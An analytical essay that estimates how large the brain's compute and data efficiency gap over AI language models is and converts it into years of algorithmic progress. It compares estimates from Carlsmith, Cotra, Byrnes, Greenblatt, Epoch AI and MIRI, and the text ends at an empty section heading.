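# How many years of AI progress is the brain's efficiency advantage worth?

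## The question and the basic formula

A person learns to read, argue and hold down a job from far less text than an AI language model needs, and perhaps with far less computation. Researchers call this difference an efficiency gap, meaning how many times more computation, or data, an AI system needs than a person to reach the same performance. Estimates range from about 10 to about 10,000. AI systems also get more efficient every year, and several groups have tried to measure how fast. The gap can therefore be expressed as the number of years AI would take to close it at that pace. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which numbers to use.

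The answer bears on how fast AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it, a period called takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a very fast takeoff. He thinks that large language models (the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that someone will eventually find one that learns more as the human cortex does. He guesses that training and running a human-level AI of that sort would take something like "one consumer gaming GPU", a single graphics chip sold for video games. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and that going from obscurity to superintelligence would take at most two years.

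Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that early versions of a new algorithm would be bad. They might be 1,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain, so matching top human experts would take 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. Reaching parity with the brain would then require algorithmic progress, which Greenblatt wrote "will take a while". If that means six months, the practical difference from Byrnes's picture is slight, but seven years would give other people time to notice and respond.

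### Training, compute and tokens

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A language model reads text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. It predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and the training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

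GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a 1,000-fold gap is three orders of magnitude. Byrnes expects his future AI to train on 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022. He has GPT-4 in mind, so that comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

This 1,000 measures something different from Greenblatt's number, though the two are easy to confuse. Byrnes compares a real training run with an imagined one, while Greenblatt compares an imagined early system with a human lifetime of learning.

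Training a model and running it also require separate compute estimates. Byrnes's guess about the gaming GPU goes back to an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is mostly about running. He gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, and argued that 10^14 FLOP per second would be more than enough. Running at that rate for 18 years, about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within a factor of roughly three of the training figure above. The two guesses are therefore consistent, provided that a brain-like AI can learn with no more compute than it would use living through a childhood at normal speed. Byrnes noted that the ratio of training compute to running compute comes out about seven orders of magnitude lower if one reasons from brains than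 if one extrapolates from language models, and he had no great explanation for the difference. A gap in running compute is therefore a poor guide to the gap in training compute, and the measured rates of progress describe training.

### Efficiency gaps and capability gaps

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each generation of algorithms is a rising line, because more compute produces more capability. Better algorithms shift the line to the left, because they reach the same capability with less compute. The horizontal distance between two lines at a given capability is an efficiency gap, and the vertical distance at a given amount of compute is a capability gap.

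A person can be placed on the same graph. A common estimate of the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood is 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 used 20 times that but does not do everything an adult does, so its point lies further right and lower than the person's. This implies that the brain is more than 20 times as efficient. The exact gap depends on how much further right GPT-4's line would have to extend to reach the person's level, which nobody can read off the graph directly.

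AI might never match human experts, however much it is scaled up. Byrnes believes that no amount of scaling will let language models found and run a large company without human help, which groups of people do all the time. If he is right, the gap is in capability, and there is no finite efficiency gap to convert into years of progress. Greenblatt's figure of 1,000 applies only if a system can match the experts, though less efficiently.

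Labs mostly use efficiency gains to train better models rather than cheaper ones. This motivates the notion of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Making the algorithms ten times as efficient is worth as much as using ten times the training compute, at least as long as the efficiency gain is the same at every scale.

### Energy, compute and data

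People who say that the brain is more efficient than AI may mean that it uses less energy, less compute, or less data. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which Los Alamos National Laboratory compares to a pair of LED bulbs. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens.

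The calculation leaves out energy because energy efficiency depends heavily on the chip, while the dispute over takeoff is about how little computation a better algorithm could need. Yearly rates of algorithmic progress are also measured in operations rather than joules. Moving a training run to a chip that uses half the electricity per operation halves the energy use but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. Similarly, Byrnes could be entirely right about compute, and his AI would still use more than ten times the brain's power, because a gaming card draws several hundred watts.

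Reducing the need for data can even increase the need for compute. A developer short of text can train a model on the same pages four times, which gets more out of each token but takes four times the computation per token. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues more generally that most plausible ways to close the data gap would take more compute than today's leading systems use.

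### The formula

Suppose that the compute needed for some fixed performance falls by a factor *r* every year. After *y* years it has fallen by *r* multiplied by itself *y* times, or r^y. The gap *G* closes when r^y equals G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

years = log(G) / log(r)

in any base, so long as it is the same base above and below. Many researchers quote a halving time instead of a yearly factor, the time in which the compute requirement falls by half. Then the formula becomes

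years = log2(G) × halving time

where log2(G) is simply the number of times one has to halve G to get down to 1.

For example, Greenblatt's 1,000-fold gap is just under ten halvings (9.97), because ten halvings make a factor of 1,024. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of 8 months for 2012 to 2023. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 80 months, or 6.6 years. The other version of the formula gives the same result. Halving every 8 months means improving 2.83-fold a year, and log(1,000) divided by log(2.83) is 6.6.

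So "a while" would be 6.6 years at the historical baseline rate, but more recent estimates of the rate are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly factor for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60, which would shrink the gap to between 1.7 and 2.5 years. Byrnes's two years would fall within that range.

The number of years depends on the logarithm of the gap, so each factor of ten adds the same amount of time, 2.2 years at an 8-month halving time. A gap of 10,000 therefore takes 8.9 years to close. An error of a factor of ten in the gap changes the answer by about two years, which is tolerable. An error in the halving time is worse because it multiplies the whole answer. For a gap of 1,000, doubling the halving time raises the answer from 6.6 years to 13.3.

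The formula also works in reverse, as a test of a proposed rate of progress. Epoch AI tests its own best guess of about tenfold a year this way. Almost six years separate GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. At tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms look.

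### What has to hold for the answer to mean anything

The formula assumes, among other things, that the rate stays constant, and there is recent reason to doubt that it will. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, along with METR's guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If a doubling applied to the 8-month halving time, 6.6 years would become 3.3, and METR's range would give anything from 2.2 to 5.1. But the estimate concerns AI progress in general, and training efficiency is only part of that. Outsiders also can't check the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found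 most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If the rate changes, one can still find the number of years by adding up log(r) year by year until the total reaches log(G).

The gap and the rate also have to measure the same quantity, and mistakes here are easy to make and hard to see. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) includes an example of how much can go wrong. Nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. This 600-fold drop implies a halving time of 9 months, which seems to confirm the 8-month figure.

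The 600-fold reduction is in dollar cost. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to engineers using it better, neither of which lowers the number of operations. The remaining factor of 40 comes from better learning algorithms (5) and better data (8). A 40-fold reduction in seven years is a halving time of about 16 months. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap in compute is worth about thirteen years of progress, rather than the seven and a half implied by the 9-month halving time for dollar cost.

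The halving time and the efficiency gap must also refer to the same kind of performance. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict the text in two standard collections, while Greenblatt's gap is about matching top human experts. A halving time for text prediction may not hold for expert-level performance.

The hardest condition to check is whether the trend leads towards the brain's efficiency at all. The brain shows only that learning on that budget is possible, and language models may not be heading there. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small-scale experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement over the period. Many of the improvements helped larger training runs more, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent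 Algorithms* counts as weak evidence against projecting the past rate forward. Byrnes goes further and argues that any long tail of improvements in language models comes from their dependence on data and compute, and that brain-like AI would not share it.

The formula assumes that the halvings continue until the gap closes. If language models levelled off at 50 times the brain's compute, the formula would still give 6.6 years for a 1,000-fold gap, even though the gap would never close. And if Byrnes is right about the other algorithm, its discovery could close most of the gap in one step, at a date that no halving time predicts.

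## Estimating the size of the gap

The compute gap is the compute used to train an AI model divided by the compute a human brain performs in a lifetime. Nobody can measure the brain's compute directly, and outsiders also have to guess the training compute of most recent models.

### The computation in a human lifetime

The usual starting point is Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, summarised in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He mostly counted signals between nerve cells. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them, and Carlsmith estimated that a neuron fires once every one to ten seconds. Synapses therefore carry 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the next neuron takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up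 to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough.

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina performs 10^9 calculations per second, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 for a whole brain, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, energy use or something else. Neural networks that predict the retina's output take far more computation, and scaling up from those gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence that his main range is too low, but he gave less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21 FLOP per second. At that rate, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, more than any known training run, so there would be no compute gap.

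Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the rate to estimate lifetime learning compute in a draft report on AI timelines, which Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) discusses in detail. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so 10^15 FLOP per second gives a total of about 10^24 FLOP. Stopping at age 18 would give 5.7 × 10^23, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the rate. Carlsmith's range for the rate puts the lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

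These numbers are estimates of a compute budget that should be enough, and the true minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge one can study is made of steel. One might work out how many bricks would be enough, but not the fewest that a better design could use. He was more convinced by the arguments that smaller budgets would be enough than by the arguments that larger ones are necessary. If he is right, the lifetime total should be lower and the gap larger.

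Cotra expected AI to learn less efficiently than a brain, so she multiplied the 10^24 by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000. This factor is in effect an estimate of the efficiency gap. One reason for it was that many models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Another was an analogy with other technologies, which tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run.

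Byrnes objected that the analogy counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated neurons into computer arithmetic. On chips that perform 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, running that arithmetic at 10^15 FLOP per second takes 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times what a brain uses. Multiplying by another 1,000 would imply 200 megawatts for one brain. Byrnes guesses that the factor should be far below 1, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly instead of simulating the cells. In his example, one line of code for a sine wave can replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

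The double-counting objection seems right about the analogy, but the argument from data is harder to dismiss. Byrnes answers it by assuming that future AI will use a brain-like algorithm and so will need about as much data as a brain. That assumption doesn't help with language models, for which 1,000 remains a reasonable but untested guess.

### The computation in a training run

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest training run Epoch AI has an estimate for is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing this by 10^24 FLOP gives a ratio of about 500.

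Many leading models use less training compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, which puts their ratios below 100. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text. Because Anthropic said "most", its largest models may have used more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of large training runs, used a guess of 3 × 10^26 for the larger model Fable 5.0 and put Anthropic's next big run at perhaps 1.5 × 10^27, which would give ratios of 300 and 1,500.

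*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) warns that Epoch AI's outside estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that almost none exist for the leading models of the past year. An error of up to that size could put Grok 4's ratio anywhere from 17 to 15,000. The uncertainty about the brain is larger. Even if the estimate of 5 × 10^26 were exactly right, Carlsmith's range would allow a ratio from 5 to 50,000.

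Like GPT-4's ratio of 20, these ratios equal the efficiency gap only if the model performs exactly as well as a person. They also rise when developers use more training compute, which is why Grok 4's ratio is 25 times GPT-4's even though algorithms improved in the two years between them.

### Forethought's five orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the gap at about 100,000. It uses the same 10^24 FLOP for the human, so only the training run differs. Forethought chose GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025, and estimated its training compute by assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. That factor is roughly 10,000, which puts GPT-6 at about 10^29 FLOP. GPT-6 would then be 100,000 times less efficient than a person if each of its operations were only as useful as one of the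 brain's. Forethought called the note rough and added that GPT-6's operations might be more or less useful than that.

The extrapolation has not held up. Each new GPT used to take about 100 times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern in the summer of 2025, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name without publishing their training compute. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, which is 200 times smaller than the extrapolation forecast.

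Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year from there, following Epoch AI's trend, it would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 10^29 only towards the end of 2028. Replacing the 10^29 forecast with Grok 4 reduces the gap from five orders of magnitude to 2.7, and using the trend value for the end of 2026 reduces it to 3.7. A 100,000-fold gap is still possible if the brain uses much less than 10^15 FLOP per second, or if models need far larger runs to match people, but the 10^29 figure is no longer a good reason to believe it.

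### Words and tokens

The data gap is easier to reconstruct because it compares two amounts of language. The figure of 100 million words by about age 13 is the one used by the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on a child-sized amount of text. That figure is rounded up generously, since recordings of young children suggest they hear a few million adult words a year, or tens of millions by age 12. At three quarters of a word per token, 100 million words is about 133 million tokens.

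In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumed instead that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, and arrived at 200 million tokens by adulthood. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is 105,000 hours, which gives 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. Patel seems to have counted each word as one token, which makes little difference here.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, Meta's Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion, Alibaba's Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Compared with 133 million tokens for a human, 15 trillion is 113,000 times as many and 40 trillion is 300,000 times as many. With Patel's figure of 200 million, the ratios are 75,000 and 200,000. So the gap is around 10^5, give or take a factor of three.

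Other figures are harder to reproduce. People often quote a gap of four orders of magnitude for a 12-year-old, which would be right for a model trained on about one trillion tokens. Patel wrote that the difference is "close to a million fold", but with his human figure of 200 million tokens, a million-fold gap would require a model trained on 200 trillion. That is possible, since he put frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions, but it is well above the size of published corpora. At ten trillion tokens, the bottom of his range, the gap would be 50,000-fold.

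### What a child sees

The word count leaves out what a child sees and handles. In a well-known 2024 estimate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun included vision. He multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years. The result was a little over a petabyte, 57 times the size of a text corpus of ten trillion tokens.

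LeCun's data rate looks too high. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps a fifth to what the first one sends. One million fibres at 10 bits a second, times 1.2, is 12 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before age 12, that comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at four bits of real information per token. Even with the corrected rate, the gap is reversed, and the child has received some 15 times more data than the model.

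Patel put a person's entire sensory input up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A 40-trillion-token corpus is still 2,000 times larger than 20 billion tokens, or 80 times larger than 500 billion. The estimates disagree about how many tokens to count for each second of experience. At four bits per token, the optic nerve estimate comes to three million tokens a second, while a hundred billion tokens spread over a childhood comes to about 260. Much of what the eye sends is redundant, because a room looks nearly the same from one moment to the next. The larger number is therefore surely too high as a measure of useful information, though there is no agreed way to say by how much.

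Patel's stronger argument is that blind and deaf people may lack abilities tied to the missing sense, but their general intelligence is intact. Vision makes up most of the sensory stream, so if the quantity of data mattered much, blindness should severely impair general thinking, and it does not. Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, and that this is enough for general intelligence.

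Experience of the world may still matter. A blind child moves around, handles objects and finds out what happens next, and those few bits may be worth more than hours of video. But the evidence counts against the factor of 15, and against any other attempt to close the gap just by adding up bits. Including what a person has seen is much fairer for a task like driving, which depends mostly on vision.

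### Prior knowledge and evolution

Many of the most striking comparisons involve a person learning one new skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system, or 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. That is a gap of a factor of 17 million, but it leaves out the teenager's 16 years of experience with moving objects, roads and other people. Counting all the waking hours in those years, about 93,000, reduces the gap to a factor of roughly 3,600. This agrees with Patel, who puts the remaining difference at three to four orders of magnitude. The estimate may still be too high, since Tesla does not have to train on every mile its customers drive.

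In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such prior knowledge matters. They changed the look of a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters, but not its rules. In some versions, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, distracting patterns hid which surfaces a player could stand on, or the whole game was turned on its side. Most of these changes slowed people down. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored almost at random. A learning algorithm, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, was largely unaffected when the objects became unrecognisable, because it did not rely on prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

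So at least a factor of ten in how fast people learn this game comes from what they already know, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on a single skill. Adjusting for prior knowledge shrinks the 10^5 gap in language much less, because the 200 million tokens include everything a person has heard or read since birth, so they already account for prior knowledge that came from those words.

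The word count leaves out knowledge that people are born with. Some researchers describe evolution as the brain's pretraining, so that the trillions of tokens a model reads merely make up for the hundreds of millions of years of evolution it missed. Patel replied that the genome is too small to hold much learned knowledge. He put it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each would fit in 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point.) In his view, evolution found something more like the settings and goals of the learning process, and the brain still has to learn the equivalent of a model's parameters after birth.

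A small genome could still greatly reduce the data a brain needs, since a good learning algorithm or a well-chosen reward such as curiosity may take very little space to write down. This would explain the gap, but AI developers would still have to find a better learning algorithm to catch up. The brain's size may also explain part of the gap, since larger models need less data, though increasing size alone can save only a limited amount.

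Patel also objects that models learn slowly even after pretraining, when they have plenty of prior knowledge. An educated person does not need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but hundreds of experts write examples and marking schemes for each skill that a developer wants a model to have. In reinforcement learning, the model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would do it once or twice. However, a frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. This looks much like human learning, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model starts the next conversation without what it learned.

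### What counts as the same performance

Measuring an efficiency gap requires a level of performance that both people and AI models reach, and this is surprisingly hard to find. Language models were already better than people in 2022 at predicting the next token, which is the easiest ability to measure. By that measure, models have no shortfall in performance, and Greenblatt and Byrnes are clearly arguing about something else.

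Different measures can rank the same models differently. In discussing the use of loss to limit AI development, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that a model's loss, its error in predicting text after the initial training, does not reflect what it later learns from reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. For any human level above both models, a researcher who matched models to people by loss would rank GPT-4.5 closer to it, while one who used the index would rank o3 closer.

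Averaging the efficiency gap over many tasks hides how much it varies between them. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, gets about two hours of practice on each of 26 Atari games and beats the human reference score on 15 of them. On *Asterix* it scores about 62,000, compared with 8,500 for the human. On *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scores 100, compared with about 70,000 for the human. A single efficiency gap for Atari would have to combine games where the system needs less practice than a person with games where nobody knows how much practice it would need to match one.

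Language models have the same uneven profile on a larger scale. They beat experts at some tasks but learn some new jobs very slowly. They also have much broader abilities than any one person. If a model could do the work of 100 different specialists, it would be fair to count 100 lifetimes of computation on the human side. That comes to 10^26 FLOP, about the upper limit that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models, and the compute gap disappears. If the standard is instead learning an unfamiliar job at a company over several months, as an adult does, breadth doesn't count, and the gap could be very large or, as Byrnes thinks, impossible to close by scaling up language models.

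Greenblatt's standard of matching top human experts lies between these two, but it doesn't specify whether the AI must learn new things as well as an expert or only do what the expert already does. Anyone who quotes a gap should say which standard they mean. The table lists the main candidates. The compute rows use runs of different sizes, and each treats its model as exactly equal to a person, which is the assumption most open to challenge.

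| Gap | What it compares | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Data: a child's visual stream against 40 trillion tokens of text | A bit from the optic nerve is worth as much as a bit of text |
| 10 | Compute: a run of 10^26 FLOP against a lifetime of 10^25 | The brain needs 10^16 FLOP per second, and a 2026 Claude model near Anthropic's stated limit equals an adult |
| 100 | Compute: the same run against 10^24 | The brain needs 10^15 FLOP per second, with the same assumption about Claude |
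| 500 | Compute: Grok 4 against 10^24 | Epoch AI's estimate is right, and Grok 4 equals an adult |
| 80 to 2,000 | Data: 40 trillion tokens against all of a person's senses | Patel's conversion of experience into tokens is roughly right |
| 1,000 | Compute: Cotra's inefficiency factor, and Greenblatt's guess for an early brain-like AI | An analogy or a judgement, with no training run behind it |
| 10,000 | Compute: a run of 10^26 FLOP against a lifetime of 10^22 | The brain needs only 10^13 FLOP per second, and the Claude model equals an adult |
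| 100,000 | Compute: Forethought's GPT-6 against 10^24 | Matching a person takes a run of 10^29 FLOP |
| 75,000 to 300,000 | Data: 15 to 40 trillion tokens against the words a person hears and reads | Only language counts, and the model equals the person |
| 1,000,000 | Data: 200 trillion tokens against 200 million | The largest private corpora are several times the size of the published ones |

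## Choosing a rate of algorithmic progress

Published rates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.3-fold to about 60-fold a year. The data are noisy, but much of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things. Some hold constant how well a model predicts text, while others hold constant its score on tests. Some measure the compute used to train a model, while others measure the price of running it. The fastest rates describe how quickly developers match a result that someone else has already achieved.

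### Rates at a fixed prediction error

The historical baseline comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues scored 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by log perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. They fitted a formula in which log perplexity falls as models get larger, train on more text and come out later. They took the effect of release date as algorithmic progress, since it shows how much less compute a newer model needs for the same log perplexity. Epoch AI, where most of the authors worked, gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. This corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction in compute a year, and the 8-month estimate to a 2.8-fold reduction.

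The estimate covers only pretraining, the initial training on text. The effects of better algorithms and bigger training runs are also hard to separate, because algorithms improved as training runs grew. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, although the central estimate hardly changed.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result. If developers with better algorithms also use more compute, the formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. If they use less compute, the estimate comes out too high. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 paper, wrote in Epoch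 AI's review of the field that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate, and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Progress nine times slower would lengthen a halving time of 8 months to six years.

### Rates at a fixed benchmark score

Prediction error is a poor measure of what people mean by human-level performance. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, measure it better. But models often go from failing a benchmark to scoring nearly perfectly within a year or two, so no single benchmark can cover a long period.

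*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assigns a capability number to each model and a difficulty number to each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare even models that have no benchmark in common. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

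The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k measures how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models within a family share their algorithms and data but differ in compute, so k is the slope of capability against compute. k averaged 0.168 across the three families. Given k, one can calculate b for any model from its capability and compute. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year.

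To gain the same 0.297 from compute alone, a developer would have to raise the natural logarithm of compute by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77. That means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or 5.9. So one year of better algorithms had the same effect as using about six times as much compute.

The two slopes are at least consistent with the reported growth in training compute. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, and subtracting 0.297 for algorithms leaves about 0.25 attributable to compute. With k at 0.168, a gain of that size requires 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports.

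The main weakness is that k comes from only 12 models, and small changes in k change the rate a lot because k is in an exponent. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from every model with known compute, which gave only 2.7-fold. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so this method counts some algorithmic gains as gains from compute. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave twentyfold.

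All these versions assume that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, an assumption that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects.

The same paper gives a second rate of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The researchers got this rate by following the models with the highest b at each date, rather than the most capable ones. The two groups differ because a developer can top the benchmarks by using a huge amount of compute with ordinary algorithms.

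Developers may also train models for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks on which leading labs publish results with other benchmarks. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about a fifth of a year's progress and could be due to chance.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance by how long the tasks a model can complete take a person. They too estimated the effect of compute within families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year. This is well below six, though easily within the Rosetta Stone range.

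### Matching an earlier model with less compute

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. MIRI's estimate of up to 60-fold a year is for this kind of progress. Frontier progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that no model has reached before. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how much compute the older algorithms would have needed, and usually nobody has tried to reach that level with them. Ho, Denain and colleagues had to extrapolate from the Llama models for this reason.

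Estimating catch-up progress requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), it found the models that had reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Each line gives a yearly rate. MIRI's weighted mean of these rates is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold, which it rounds to 60-fold, while the median is only 16-fold.

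The mean is so much higher because the individual rates range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold rate comes from the 45-point threshold, where the record-setting models span only seven months, starting with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its level, since the field had not improved its algorithms by an order of magnitude in a week. Dropping this threshold lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

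Aaron Scher, who made the estimate, reran it without Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, and got a mean of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold. So the high rates don't depend entirely on two inefficient models, but the median is clearly safer to use. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix and got a median of about tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold. They trusted it less than their main method. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month, the improvement would be 244-million-fold per year.

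Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, beat it on benchmarks, and took roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is a catch-up rate of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it costs more to run on the same tests despite being smaller. Some of the saving in training compute is therefore offset by a higher cost each time someone uses the model.

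Distillation also helps developers catch up faster. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model ends up nearly as good for a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. This counts as a 33-fold efficiency gain under the usual method, which leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. MIRI included them, which is reasonable for estimating how soon other developers can match a leading model, since those developers will use whatever models exist. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so it is hard to separate out the distilled models.

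### Costs in dollars

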